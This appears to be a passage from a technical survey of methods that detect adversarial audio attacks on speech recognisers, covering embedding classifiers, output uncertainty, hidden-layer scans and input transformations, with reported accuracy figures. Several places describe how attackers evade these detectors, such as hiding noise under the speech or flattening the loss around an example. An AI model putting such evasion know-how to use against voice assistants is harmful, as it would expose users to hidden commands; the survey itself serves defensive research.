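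### Telling attacks apart

A fingerprint is a nuisance in a general detector, but it could help an investigator who wants to know which program made a recording. For this purpose, *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (Villalba, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) adapted the x-vector, a technique for recognising speakers, in a project for DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. A network computes values for each frame, takes their mean and standard deviation over the whole recording, and condenses these into ten numbers, called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of recordings with the same kind of attack closer together and those of different kinds further apart. The network receives the complete altered recording, so it must also learn to disregard the words and the voice.

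The detector was trained on eight variants of standard attacks against speaker identification. It identified the correct variant, or classified benign audio as benign, in 90.2% of cases. Most errors were between similar variants, such as two versions of one algorithm that differ only in how they measure the size of the perturbation.

The network did worse on attacks against speech recognition. Without adjustment, it classified 5% of them correctly and mistook about half of the adversarial recordings for benign ones. Villalba and colleagues then fitted a new final classifier to 100 examples from speech recognition. Accuracy rose to 50% across five classes, but only 31% of benign recordings were classified as benign, so an assistant with that detector would refuse about two out of three ordinary commands.

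To simulate an unknown attack, Villalba and colleagues retrained the network without any version of Carlini and Wagner's method. They then tested whether it could tell if two recordings contained the same attack. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. The rate was between 8% and 13% for attacks in the training data, and between 37% and 44% for those left out. Their summary reports a lower figure of about 19% for detecting unknown attacks, but that test assumed every recording was adversarial and measured only whether the network could identify the attack as new. When benign recordings were included, the rate was 37.3%.

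Little has followed for speech recognisers. When Li and colleagues surveyed the safety of embodied AI in 2026, the network of Samizade and colleagues was still the only trained audio classifier that they listed for them. Work on speaker identification has gone further. Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, try to isolate the perturbation before they classify it. A denoising network estimates the clean speech x̂ from the incoming recording x′, and the classifier receives only the difference,

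δ̂ = x′ − x̂.

With eight attacks on one speaker-identification model, this gave an AUROC of 0.982. The more interesting test used four attacks and four victim models, and left one attack out of training at a time. The AUROC on the missing attack was 0.983, 0.980, 0.956 or 0.916, depending on the attack. These results are far better than those of 2021. But three of the four attacks are variations on the same gradient step, so when one of them is left out, the detector has still trained on similar attacks. The lowest figure is for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which isn't similar to any of the others and so is the closest to a new attack. At the equal-error threshold, the detector missed about 15% of the Carlini and Wagner recordings and wrongly flagged about 15% of benign ones, which would mean three refusals a day in the household with 20 commands.

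Joshi and colleagues also found that a classifier could identify which of the four victim models an attack had targeted with 72% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. The trace an attack leaves depends on the model under attack as well as on the attack program. This makes it less likely that one audio detector could serve any recogniser, because its training data may need examples made against each one.

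### Noise hidden under the speech

All of these detectors work better when the attacker leaves noise in the pauses and high-frequency bands. Li, Ma and Luo argue that an attack on DeepSpeech has to disturb the whole recording. DeepSpeech processes the audio both forwards and backwards, so each part of its output depends on every moment of the input, and gradient descent will alter every moment. Their argument fits an attacker who puts no limit on where the noise may go, but one of the three attacks in their own experiments confines the noise to the parts where someone is speaking.

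The network of Samizade and colleagues detected far fewer adversarial examples when the noise was confined to the speech. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 84% of ordinary Carlini and Wagner examples in which the attacker had changed a key word, such as a name, but 19% of those with confined noise. For attacks that replaced the entire sentence, the share fell from 85% to 41%.

Li, Ma and Luo propose a detector that splits each recording into short frames and passes their MFCCs to AlexNet, an image classification network. Splitting produces many training examples from each recording, which helps when adversarial audio is slow to make. The detector caught 98% of hidden keyword changes but only 56% of hidden sentence changes, while AlexNet without splitting caught 79% of the sentence changes. The paper does not explain this reversal. Its exact figures should be treated with some caution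 because the results table and the text name different speech datasets. It also does not report a test on an attack left out of training.

Hiding noise this way is not difficult. *MUTE* (2026), which adds noise to people's recordings to prevent misuse of their voices, concentrates the noise in the loudest parts of the speech so that denoising software is less likely to remove it. The privacy tool in *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) regenerates the audio with a neural network instead of adding a small, bounded noise. Schönherr and colleagues (2018) and Qin and colleagues (2019) published masking attacks, which place noise beneath louder sounds, but Samizade and colleagues, Nielsen and Tan, and Li, Ma and Luo all left these attacks out of their tests.

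## Detectors that examine the recogniser's own outputs and activations

Audio classifiers often fail on attacks missing from their training data, because each attack program leaves its own kind of noise. A detector that uses the recogniser's outputs and activations can instead measure the noise's effect on the recogniser. That effect should be similar for all targeted attacks, since each makes the recogniser output words that poorly match the sound.

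### Why a forced transcript should look uncertain

To make a recogniser transcribe a question about the weather as "unlock the door", an attacker has to lower the probabilities of the tokens that fit the sound and raise those of the target tokens, step after step. The recogniser can output a token with a probability of 0.97 or 0.55, as long as every other token is less probable. A higher probability usually requires a louder perturbation, which the acoustic loss penalises, so the attacker has a reason to stop at 0.55. At many steps of a quiet adversarial example, the top token should therefore be only slightly more probable than the next, whereas clear speech leaves one obvious candidate at most steps.

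The standard measure of this uncertainty is the Shannon entropy of the token distribution p,

H(p) = −Σ_i p(i) · ln p(i).

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. On clear speech, a recogniser with only four tokens might assign them the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The first token contributes 0.03 to the sum and each of the others 0.046, for a total of about 0.17 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A forced step might have the probabilities (0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05), which give about 1.11 nats, not far below the maximum of 1.39. The most likely token is the same in both cases, so the transcript does not show the difference.

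The recogniser produces these probabilities in one ordinary pass, and the defender can learn the usual range of entropy from benign speech alone. But the argument depends on the attacker wanting a quiet perturbation and a particular transcript. An attacker who accepts more noise can make the network favour the target text by a wider margin, and one who only wants a wrong transcript may find one that the network outputs with confidence.

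### A first test on spoken digits

*Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on a small hybrid recogniser for strings of digits. Its network has two hidden layers of 100 units and 95 outputs, which stand for fragments of the spoken digits. The detector computes the entropy of these outputs at every time step and keeps the highest value in the recording. The researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to these maxima from 1,000 benign recordings. The detector flags a recording if its maximum lies too many standard deviations from the benign mean.

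The adversarial examples came from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and cuts the perturbation back whenever it exceeds a size limit. On 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial recordings, the entropy gave an AUROC of 0.989. When the researchers lowered the size limit by more than half, the AUROC rose to 0.997, so quieter perturbations were, if anything, easier to detect. This fits the argument about narrow margins.

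Däubener and colleagues also wanted to know whether networks designed to express doubt would do better. They tried three:

- a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of fixed values;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at each pass;
- a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks.

Each of these gives several predictions p₁ to p_T for the same sound, and their average p serves as the final prediction. The researchers could then measure how far the predictions disagree, for example by the mutual information,

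MI = H(p) − (1/T) · Σ_t H(p_t).

If one network gives "five" a probability of 1 and another gives "nine" a probability of 1, each output has an entropy of zero. Their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0.69. If both networks split their probability evenly between the two digits, the average has the same entropy as each network's output, so the mutual information is zero.

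Measures of disagreement were unreliable. With the larger perturbations, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.993 for the ensemble, but only 0.794 for the Bayesian network and 0.498 for dropout, which is no better than guessing. The AUROC for the variance of the predictions stayed below 0.67 in all three. The entropy of the average prediction reached between 0.978 and 0.990 for every kind of network, so a defender gains little by replacing an ordinary network with one that needs more computation.

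These scores come from an easy setting. The recogniser's vocabulary was only the ten digits, and many of the attacks only partly succeeded. On the three special networks, the recogniser output only 40% to 70% of the target correctly, and a partly successful attack may leave more uncertainty than a fully successful one. Däubener and colleagues called for a test with a large vocabulary.

### Fifty transcripts of one recording

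*Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin, 2020) applies dropout to DeepSpeech, which transcribes full sentences. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on any single unit. This detector also uses it when transcribing. It transcribes the recording 50 times, each time randomly switching off units with a probability of 0.1. An adversarial example relies on many small, finely tuned effects inside the network that together produce the target text, and switching off random units should disrupt them.

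Fifty probability tables have an average, but fifty texts do not. The detector therefore uses the medoid, the transcript with the smallest total edit distance to all the others:

ŷ = argmin_y Σ_i d(y, y_i).

It then builds a histogram of the transcripts' distances from ŷ. If three passes give "turn on the light", "turn on the light" and "turn on a light", the medoid ŷ is "turn on the light" and the distances are 0, 0 and 3. A benign recording should give a histogram concentrated at zero. The best classifier was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes of points. Its input was the histogram's first four moments, which describe its average, spread and shape.

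The researchers took 500 recordings of about five seconds from Common Voice, made an adversarial version of each with every attack, and held back 30% for testing. They trained the classifier on the attack they expected to be hardest to detect, in which the attacker included dropout in the optimisation. The classifier correctly labelled 88.5% of the test recordings for that attack, 96.5% for the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack, and 92.0% for the masking attack of Qin and colleagues. When the detector switched off only 5% of units, accuracy on the Carlini and Wagner attack was 76.7%.

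The output texts were more useful for detection than the probability tables, where a simple threshold on variance classified 83.3% of the Carlini and Wagner set correctly. In a preliminary comparison, an entropy detector reached 90.5% on that set and 88.0% on the dropout-aware attack, so the 50 dropout passes clearly improved accuracy on the first attack but barely on the second. Dropout has a larger advantage in AUROC, with 0.92 against 0.81 for the first attack and 0.95 against 0.88 for the second. An accuracy of 96.5% on a balanced test set requires an AUROC of at least 0.93, so the accuracy and AUROC figures must come from slightly different scores or data.

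The detector also needs adversarial examples for training, and all of those in the speech tests carried the same target command. It counts edited characters without dividing by the length of the text, so a long sentence can have a higher count than a short one. Jayashankar and colleagues also hid commands in street noise and rustling leaves. This noise, when unaltered, gave a different histogram from ordinary speech, and they trained a separate classifier for it that was right in 93.9% of cases. A baseline learned from speech may therefore not apply to other sounds that a home microphone picks up.

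### How DistriBlock works

DistriBlock, by Pizarro and colleagues, again uses a single pass but extracts more information from it. At each time step t, it computes six numbers from the token distribution p_t. Four of them describe the distribution itself: its entropy and the largest, smallest and median token probabilities. In the four-token example, the maximum falls from 0.97 on clear speech to 0.55 in the forced step, while the median rises from 0.01 to 0.20 and the minimum from 0.01 to 0.05.

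The other two numbers compare neighbouring steps. A sound usually spans several overlapping frames, so the distribution should change gradually, and a perturbation may make it jump. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the change as

D_KL(p_t ‖ p_{t+1}) = Σ_i p_t(i) · ln [p_t(i) / p_{t+1}(i)].

It depends on the order of the two distributions. From the confident distribution above to the uncertain one it is 0.48, and in the other direction 0.98. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both with their midpoint m = ½(p_t + p_{t+1}):

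D_JS = ½ · D_KL(p_t ‖ m) + ½ · D_KL(p_{t+1} ‖ m).

For the same pair it is 0.14 in either order.

A recording now has six series of numbers, each with one value per time step. DistriBlock reduces each series to a single score by taking its mean, median, maximum or minimum over time, which gives 24 possible scores. The "mean-median" score, for instance, is the mean over time of the median token probability.

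Pizarro and colleagues built three kinds of detector from these scores. The simplest fits a Gaussian to one score on benign speech and flags recordings that are improbable under it, as in the digit experiment. The second is an ensemble that takes the majority vote of three, five, seven or nine such classifiers. The third is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 72 units that takes all the scores as input. Training it requires adversarial examples, but only a few. The researchers used 80 Carlini and Wagner examples and 80 benign recordings.

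### What DistriBlock detects

The tests cover seven recognisers in four languages (English, German, Italian and Mandarin). Three have a recurrent decoder, two use wav2vec 2.0 and two are transformers. The seven vocabularies range from 32 characters to 21,128 tokens. For each recogniser, the researchers compared 100 benign recordings with 100 adversarial versions from each attack, and used another 100 of each to choose among the scores. The targeted attacks almost always produced the exact target text, so incomplete attacks cannot explain the results here. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven recognisers. It includes two older detectors, noise flooding and temporal dependency, which the researchers ran on the same recordings. The Gaussian classifier uses the mean-median score.

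| Attack and comparison speech | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock, Gaussian | DistriBlock, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, clean speech | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Carlini and Wagner, noisy speech | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Masking attack, clean speech | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| PGD (untargeted), clean speech | 0.796 | 0.742 | 0.866 | 0.796 |
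| Kenansville (untargeted), clean speech | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.898 | 0.919 |
| Genetic (untargeted), clean speech | 0.594 | 0.550 | 0.597 | 0.694 |

Uncertainty separates benign recordings from targeted attacks almost perfectly in four languages and three architectures. The neural network detects the masking attack, which was not in its training data, as well as the attack it was trained on. Background noise in the benign recordings lowers the Gaussian classifier's average only to 0.970. With noise, however, the classifier's lead over the older detectors is less consistent, and one of them beat it on three of the seven recognisers, including both Mandarin ones. The comparison may also understate how well temporal dependency performs, because that method works best on longer recordings and the researchers used clips of at most five seconds to save computing time.

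Detectors with high AUROC values again miss many attacks at a usable threshold. The researchers aimed for at most 1% false positives on a separate validation set. Averaged over the two targeted attacks and over clean and noisy speech, the Gaussian classifier was right in 91.6% of cases, which implies that it caught about 84% of the attacks. The corresponding shares are about 86% for the neural network, 76% for temporal dependency (with 3% false positives) and 71% for noise flooding. On the English recogniser with a recurrent decoder and an added language model, the Gaussian classifier caught only about 64%, although its AUROC on clean speech was still 0.95. In the household with 20 commands a day, a 1% false positive rate means one wrongly refused command every five days, which people might accept, but the Gaussian classifier would on average miss roughly one attack in six.

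The ensembles did not help with targeted attacks. Accuracy fell slightly as the number of voters grew, from 91.5% with three to 90.0% with nine. The added classifiers used weaker scores, and classifiers whose scores are computed from the same distributions probably make many of the same mistakes.

Uncertainty is a less reliable sign of untargeted attacks. PGD raised the word error rate to 102% on both the German recogniser and the English transformer, yet the neural network detector's AUROC was near chance, at 0.498 on the first and 0.519 on the second. An untargeted attack does not have to force a chosen text against the evidence in the audio, so the recogniser may output a wrong text quite confidently. The Gaussian classifier did better, at 0.779 and 0.750, perhaps because it had not learned what one particular targeted attack looks like.

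The genetic attack is even harder to detect, but it does much less damage to the transcripts. The results for Kenansville are more encouraging, since an AUROC of about 0.9 shows that the recogniser's uncertainty can reveal an attack that adds no noise. But Pizarro and colleagues tested the detectors on the strongest of three versions of Kenansville, because the milder two did little harm. On the English transformer, the milder versions gave word error rates of 14% and 4% against the true text, compared with 41% for the strongest.

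On the three untargeted attacks together, the Gaussian classifier was right in 69.5% of cases and the five-voter ensemble in 73.5%, both better than the older detectors. But the researchers required each threshold to catch at least half of the attacks, even where this broke the 1% limit on false positives. As a result, the Gaussian classifier flagged 49% of the benign recordings and the ensemble 42%. The neural network flagged 15% and caught only a little over half of the attacks. At these rates, the household with 20 commands a day would have between three and ten of them refused.

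With the neural network, DistriBlock added about 20 milliseconds per recording on a data-centre graphics card, or less than 5% of the average transcription time. An attacker who knows the detector can defeat it, but the resulting recording is much noisier.

### Why the median works

The mean-median score ranked first of the 24 scores, with an average AUROC of 0.9872 on Carlini and Wagner examples, just ahead of the mean entropy at 0.9871. Entropy is a clear measure of uncertainty, but Pizarro and colleagues were surprised that the median did equally well and left the reason as an open question.

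Part of the answer may lie in how a network produces probabilities. It first gives every token a raw score z_i and then converts the scores with the softmax function,

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

When one token dominates, the softmax sum is almost equal to exp(z_top), so the median probability is roughly exp(−(z_top − z_median)). It therefore measures the gap between the top token's logit and that of a typical implausible token. The largest probability is a poor measure of this gap because it cannot exceed 1. If it rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the probability left for all other tokens shrinks tenfold, and so does the median if those tokens keep their proportions. This would explain why the median and the entropy both did better than the mean of the maximum, which scored 0.962. It does not explain why the mean of the minimum, which should respond in the same way, scored only 0.954. Nobody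 appears to have tested the explanation directly.

The weak results of the step-to-step comparisons are easier to understand. Averaged over time, the Kullback-Leibler divergence scored 0.916 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence 0.672. These comparisons assume gradual change between steps, which suits recognisers such as DeepSpeech that label every frame. In an encoder-decoder model, neighbouring steps belong to different tokens, so their distributions differ even when the speech is clear. Five of the seven recognisers were encoder-decoder models.

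The best score also varies between recognisers. For the English recogniser with the added language model, the highest probability reached anywhere in the recording gave an AUROC of 0.99, well above that of the mean-median score. However, a defender needs adversarial examples for that recogniser to discover this. The ranking that put the mean-median score first also used adversarial examples, generated with the Carlini and Wagner attack. The Gaussian classifier can therefore be fitted using only benign speech, but choosing which score it should use still depends partly on adversarial examples.

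### Scanning the hidden layers

An attack may disturb the recogniser's hidden layers more clearly than its output token distribution. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, looked for unusually high activations in these layers. They reasoned that an adversarial example need not disturb a whole layer, so the detector should search for the group of units that is most abnormal when taken together.

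The detector first records the activations of one layer on several hundred benign recordings. For a new recording, it then gives every unit a p-value, which is roughly the share of benign recordings that activated this unit at least as strongly. A small p-value means an unusually high activation. On benign speech the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 20% of them should be 0.2 or less. A group of N units, of which N_α have p-values no higher than α, receives the score

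F = max_α N · KL(N_α / N, α),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed share of small p-values and the expected share α.

A layer with thousands of units has too many possible groups to check one by one. But for any α, the best group consists of exactly the units whose p-values are no higher than α, so the detector can sort the units by p-value and score the first one, the first two, and so on. Every unit in such a group counts as extreme, so N_α / N is 1 and the score simplifies to k · ln(1/α_k), where k is the size of the group and α_k is its largest p-value. In a layer of 1,000 units, about 200 should have p-values of 0.2 or lower on benign speech, which gives a score of 200 × 1.61, or 322. If 500 units have p-values that low on another recording, the score is 805.

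The results depend heavily on the layer. On DeepSpeech with the Carlini and Wagner attack, the best of four layers gave an AUROC of 0.973 on Common Voice recordings and 0.982 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The next layer in the table gave 0.903 on Common Voice and 0.527 on LibriSpeech. For the masking attack on Lingvo, the best layer reached only 0.755 and the other three were close to chance. Akinwande and colleagues left the choice of layer to future work, so the best figures apply to a defender who already knows which layer to use.

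On LibriSpeech, the second layer had an AUROC of 0.038, so it separated the two classes almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. The adversarial recordings produced fewer unusually high activations there than benign speech did. A version of the detector that also looked for unusually low activations might be able to use such layers.

The way the recordings were chosen weakens the evidence somewhat. In the Common Voice test, the benign recordings came from the collection's training part and the adversarial ones from its test part, so some of the difference between them may not be due to the attack. In the Lingvo test, the benign and adversarial examples came from different recordings in the same part. This test gave the weakest results, but it also used a different recogniser and attack.

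### How steep the ground is around a recording

Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022) observe in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that a finished attack lies close to the edge of the region where the recogniser outputs the target text. Their detector measures how quickly the recogniser's loss and transcript change when the audio changes slightly. It resembles the methods that transform the audio, but it uses the recogniser's gradient to choose one direction of the change.

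Let y be the transcript of the incoming recording x, whether right or wrong. The detector computes the gradient of the loss for y and scales it to length one, which gives the direction g in which that loss rises fastest. It also picks a random direction p perpendicular to g. It then transcribes four altered recordings, x + g, x − g, x + p and x − p. For each, it records the change in the loss and the edit distance between the new transcript and y, divided by the length of the transcript. These eight numbers go to an anomaly detector trained only on benign speech.

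As expected, maps of the loss around individual recordings show that it changes little near correctly transcribed speech, while a small change to a targeted adversarial example sharply changes both the loss and the transcript. The table gives the share of recordings that the detector flagged on DeepSpeech and on a version of its successor, DeepSpeech2, with 150 recordings in each row.

| Recordings | Flagged on DeepSpeech | Flagged on DeepSpeech2 |
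|---|---|---|
| Targeted adversarial examples | 100% | 100% |
| Untargeted, repeated gradient steps | 80% | 86% |
| Untargeted, single gradient step | 57% | 22% |
| Benign speech with added noise | 6% | 5% |
| Benign speech, correctly transcribed | 3% | 1% |
| Benign speech, wrongly transcribed | 4% | 8% |

As with DistriBlock, targeted attacks are easy to detect and untargeted ones are much harder. The last row matters for any detector based on the recogniser's behaviour, because ordinary transcription mistakes might look like attacks. In these tests they mostly did not, and Zong and colleagues suggest that ordinary mistakes are less severe than those an attacker causes. However, their benign speech was clearly read English, on which even the mistakes are probably small. They also expected that an attacker who knew the method could flatten the surroundings of an adversarial example, and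 ran experiments to confirm this.

### Access to the recogniser, and newer methods

DistriBlock cannot work with a transcription service that returns only text. Even if the service also returned the five most likely words with their probabilities, the median and minimum would be unavailable and the entropy could only be approximated. Activation scanning needs the values in a hidden layer, dropout uncertainty needs control over the network's units, and the method of Zong and colleagues needs gradients. The company that runs the recogniser has access to all of these.

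A more recent method needs to control how the recogniser runs but does not look inside it. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, run the same recogniser in three number formats, one with 32 bits and two with 16. The shorter formats round every intermediate result more coarsely. Benign speech should survive this, while an attack tuned to one format may not. The detector transcribes the recording in all K formats and averages the word error rate over every pair of transcripts:

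D(x) = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} WER(f_i(x), f_j(x)).

The three formats form three pairs. As in DistriBlock, a Gaussian fitted to benign speech serves as the baseline. The researchers also combined D(x) with DistriBlock's mean entropy, which they chose over the slightly higher-ranked median.

The paper reports that the number format hardly affected ordinary accuracy in 18 trained versions of four kinds of recogniser, including Whisper, with one exception. Whisper's word error rate on clear English speech stayed within 0.02 percentage points across formats. But the word error rate of an English encoder-decoder model trained in one of the 16-bit formats doubled from 2.9% to 5.8% when it was run in the other. On such a recogniser, benign recordings would often give different transcripts, so the detector would have to tolerate more disagreement. The paper describes the detector as competitive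 with earlier ones. It needs three passes, compared with 50 for dropout uncertainty and one for DistriBlock.

Research on Whisper's hallucinations gives some reason to doubt that output probabilities will always reveal a transcript that the audio does not support. These hallucinations are fluent but unsupported transcripts, similar to those an attack can produce, though no attacker is involved. Whisper computes three measures for checking its output: the average log-probability of the text, how repetitive the text is, and the probability that the recording contains no speech. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on these measures detected hallucinations with an F1 score of only 23.6%, where 100% would mean no misses and no false alarms. The measures did not distinguish hallucinations from the effects of poor audio quality.

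The hidden layers were more informative. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper on recordings without speech. They found that a linear boundary in the activations of its encoder, the part that processes the sound, could separate hallucinations from other outputs, and that the separation improved towards the deeper layers. Akinwande and colleagues saw no such orderly pattern in DeepSpeech, but they looked only for high activations in four layers, whereas a linear boundary can give each unit its own weight and sign.

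## Detectors that change the audio and compare transcripts

A customer who gets only text from a transcription service can still submit a recording twice, once unchanged and once slightly altered, and compare the transcripts.

A mild change to the audio should alter the transcript of an adversarial example but not that of ordinary speech. The attacker computes a perturbation for one exact waveform, adjusting tens of thousands of samples until their tiny effects on the recogniser add up to the target text. A filter or coarser rounding changes all of those samples at once, in a way the attacker did not allow for. Recognising ordinary speech should not depend on such precise values, since recognisers have to work over telephone lines, through cheap microphones and on compressed internet calls.

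These detectors work best when an attack ends close to the edge of the region where the recogniser outputs the target text. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) note in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that black-box attacks on classifiers may end some distance from such a boundary. The earliest detectors described below were tested against only one attack, the black-box genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues.

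### From two transcripts to a decision

As described earlier, WaveGuard flags a recording x when its transcript f(x) changes too much under a transformation g:

d(f(x), f(g(x))) > τ.

Hussain and colleagues measure the distance d with their version of the CER, which divides by the length of the longer text. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.33 and someone says "turn on the light" in three recordings. An attacker has altered two of them. The transcripts in the table are invented.

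| Recording | Transcript as received | Transcript after the transformation | CER | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | turn on the light | turn on a light | 3/17 = 0.18 | Passes |
| Targeted attack | unlock the door | turn on the light | 10/17 = 0.59 | Flagged |
| Untargeted attack | dern an o lie | dern on o lie | 1/13 = 0.08 | Passes |

The detector misses the last recording because the transformation barely changes its transcript. The transcript is nonsense, but the rule measures only how much the text changes.

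Hussain and colleagues set the threshold τ using 50 recordings from outside their test set and adversarial versions of them made with each attack. For each transformation and recogniser, they chose the τ that classified these recordings most accurately. The values lie between 0.26 and 0.48, so a benign recording can change by a quarter of its characters and still pass. This procedure needs examples of the attacks and gives false alarms and misses equal weight. It also measures the false alarm rate only in steps of 2%, because there are 50 benign recordings.

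A defender could instead transform several thousand ordinary commands, sort the resulting distances and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes this approach for systems that verify a speaker's identity, where the distance is the change in the verification score after a program cleans the audio. The threshold there comes only from unattacked recordings. The defender then knows roughly how many false alarms to expect on similar speech, but not how many attacks the detector will catch.

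### Early detectors for one-word commands

Researchers first used changes to the audio to repair adversarial examples. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) cites two attempts. Rounding the samples more coarsely recovered the original word for 63.8% of the genetic attack's examples. Removing high frequencies recovered the original text for about 90% of Carlini and Wagner examples but noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary speech.

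Detecting an adversarial example is easier than recovering the correct transcript, because the altered copy only has to produce a different transcript from the original. Pizarro and colleagues list delay and audible artefacts among the drawbacks of input transformations. A detector alters only a copy of the audio, and the assistant acts on the transcript of the original, so users notice the artefacts only when they cause false alarms.

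Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita worked with a recogniser of single spoken commands. They made 1,800 adversarial examples with the genetic attack and added 1,800 benign recordings. The output is a single word, so their detector needs no distance or threshold and simply flags a recording when the word changes. They tried six transformations:

- compression with MP3 or AAC, formats mainly for music;
- compression with Speex or Opus, formats for internet calls;
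- a band-pass filter, which keeps only the frequencies of human speech;
- panning, which spreads the sound unevenly over two stereo channels, combined with lengthening the recording by 1%.

They then combine the six by vote. The simplest version flags a recording with at least three votes. Another version uses half of the recordings to learn the best threshold, which was two votes.

Noise flooding instead adds random noise to a recording in fixed steps until the recogniser's output changes. The noise level at that point is the flooding score, and a low score suggests an attack. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* tests noise across all frequencies and noise confined to each of four 2,000-hertz bands. A classifier built from decision trees then combines the five scores. The adversarial examples again came from the genetic attack on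 one-word commands.

The table shows the results of both projects. The false positive rates can be calculated from the other two columns and the test set sizes.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 93.7% | 70.7% | 5% |
| AAC compression | 95.0% | 81.2% | 4% |
| Opus compression | 94.5% | 81.8% | 5% |
| Speex compression | 93.7% | 88.5% | 6% |
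| Panning and lengthening | 95.8% | 82.4% | 4% |
| Band-pass filter | 97.3% | 40.6% | 1% |
| Vote, three of six | 96.1% | 88.1% | 4% |
| Vote, two of six | 93.5% | 91.2% | 6% |
| Noise flooding, 0 to 2,000 hertz | 88.3% | 94.5% | 12% |
| Noise flooding, 6,000 to 8,000 hertz | 82.0% | 91.5% | 19% |
| Noise flooding, five scores combined | 91.8% | 93.5% | 8% |

The survey by Huynh and colleagues gives the two figures in the last row for both noise flooding and a detector that compares voice and video. The figures are correct for noise flooding, so those for the other detector need checking.

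Noise flooding catches slightly more attacks than voting but also raises slightly more false alarms, so neither is clearly better. It also needs many more passes through the recogniser, since each of the five scores takes one pass per noise step. Noise at low frequencies, which carry most of the information in speech, worked better than noise at high frequencies. Detectors that examine the audio itself do better at high frequencies, because they look for the perturbation rather than its effect on the recogniser.

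These high precision figures depend on a test set in which half the recordings are attacks. If one command in a thousand were an attack, the two-vote detector would still catch 91.2% of them, but only about one alarm in 70 would be genuine.

More than half of the benign commands that the two-vote detector wrongly flagged were ones the recogniser had misheard anyway. The recogniser understood only 40.4% of them, compared with 92.7% of the benign commands that the detector let through. A user might prefer being asked to repeat a misheard command to having the wrong one carried out, so many of the false alarms may do little harm. Zong and colleagues found the reverse with their gradient-based detector, which flagged few of the recogniser's ordinary mistakes, though they tested it on full sentences of clearly read speech.

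Rajaratnam and colleagues also compared the attacks that the two-vote detector missed with those it caught. The attack had raised the recording's average frequency by 988 hertz in the missed examples and by 1,176 hertz in the detected ones. The missed perturbations were somewhat lower in frequency and so closer to the speech, where a transformation can't remove them without damaging the words. An attacker could exploit this by keeping the noise within the frequencies of speech, although Rajaratnam and colleagues expect listeners to notice it more easily there.

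### The five transformations in WaveGuard

WaveGuard applies the same comparison to full sentences. Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations, all of which discard information that people hardly need for understanding speech.

Quantisation rounds each sample to one of a small number of levels. The chosen setting was 6 bits, or 64 levels. A 16-bit recording has 65,536 levels, so 64 evenly spaced levels would be 1,024 apart. Carlini and Wagner's attack changes each sample by at most 100, so most samples round to the same level with or without the perturbation. The rounding also adds errors of up to 512, which can mask whatever remains of the perturbation.

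Resampling reduces the recording from 16,000 samples a second to 6,000 and then fills the gaps by interpolation. A recording at 6,000 samples a second can't represent frequencies above 3,000 hertz, so resampling removes any part of the perturbation above that limit.

Shelf filtering turns down the lowest and highest frequencies without removing them completely. To set the limits for each recording, the program computes the average frequency of each frame, weighted by how strong each frequency is, and takes the median over all frames. It then turns down everything above 1.5 times this median and everything below a tenth of it. If the median is 1,500 hertz, the limits are 2,250 and 150 hertz.

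Mel extraction and inversion converts the waveform into a mel spectrogram with 80 bands and then rebuilds a waveform from it. The spectrogram contains the energy in each band but not the phase, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. The program has to estimate the phase, and also how the energy was spread within each band. Hussain and colleagues found that these estimates are inexact enough for the rebuilt recording to have different mel features from the original. The process can therefore disrupt a perturbation even when the recogniser uses mel features itself, as many do.

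Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats speech as a sound made by the vocal folds and shaped by the throat and mouth, which act as a filter. It predicts each sample from the p samples before it:

x(n) = Σ_{k=1}^{p} a_k · x(n − k) + e(n).

The coefficients a_k describe the filter, and the error e(n) represents the sound of the vocal folds. For each 25-millisecond window, the program finds the coefficients that minimize the error. It then replaces the error with random noise and passes the noise through the filter. With p = 20, this reduces the 400 samples in a window to 20 numbers, which preserve most of what distinguishes one speech sound from another. A perturbation affects the output only if it changes those numbers, and therefore the speech sounds themselves.

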